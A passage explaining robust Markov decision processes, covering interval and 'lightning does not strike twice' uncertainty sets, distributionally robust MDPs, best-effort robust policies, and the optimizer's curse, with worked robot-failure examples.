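A worst-case guarantee matters whenever nobody knows which of the allowed models is correct, even if the environment is not hostile. For a fixed policy in an interval model, some allowed model has the certified failure probability, so no lower number would be valid for the whole set. Anyone who finds the number too pessimistic has to argue that some models should be excluded from the set.

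Intervals often make the guarantee looser than necessary, because they ignore links between transitions and allow every probability to be at its worst at once. Grand-Clément describes a type of uncertainty set called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many states can deviate from their estimates. If only one of the robot's two slip probabilities can differ from 0.2, the worst case for "drive on" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 instead of 0.27, which is within the limit of 0.25.

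Ou and Bi also describe distributionally robust MDPs, which treat the transition probabilities as random, with a distribution that can be any member of a given family. Suppose each slip probability is between 0.1 and 0.2 on at least 90% of floors and never above 0.3. In the worst case, the middle cell then has an average slip probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the robot that drives on fails with probability 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.189. This is an average over floors, and on some floors the robot may still fail with probability 0.27.

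Abate and colleagues keep the worst-case guarantee and use the other allowed models only to break ties. In their example, an agent starts in a state without reward and tries to reach one where it earns 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0 and neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and counts as optimal. But the second action is better for every positive ξ. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, its value is 2.47, compared with 1.41 for the first.

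A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy does at least as well in every allowed model and better in at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, at least one optimal robust policy is best-effort, and they can find one with little more computation than robust value iteration. Choosing such a policy leaves the certified worst-case bound unchanged.

Choosing the policy with the best nominal value also introduces a bias, which Ou and Bi call the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten policies all fail with probability 0.1, and independent, normally distributed estimates of these probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest estimate will be 0.069 on average. A designer who picks that policy and reports its estimate will usually be too optimistic, even though each estimate is unbiased and the true probabilities were not chosen adversarially.
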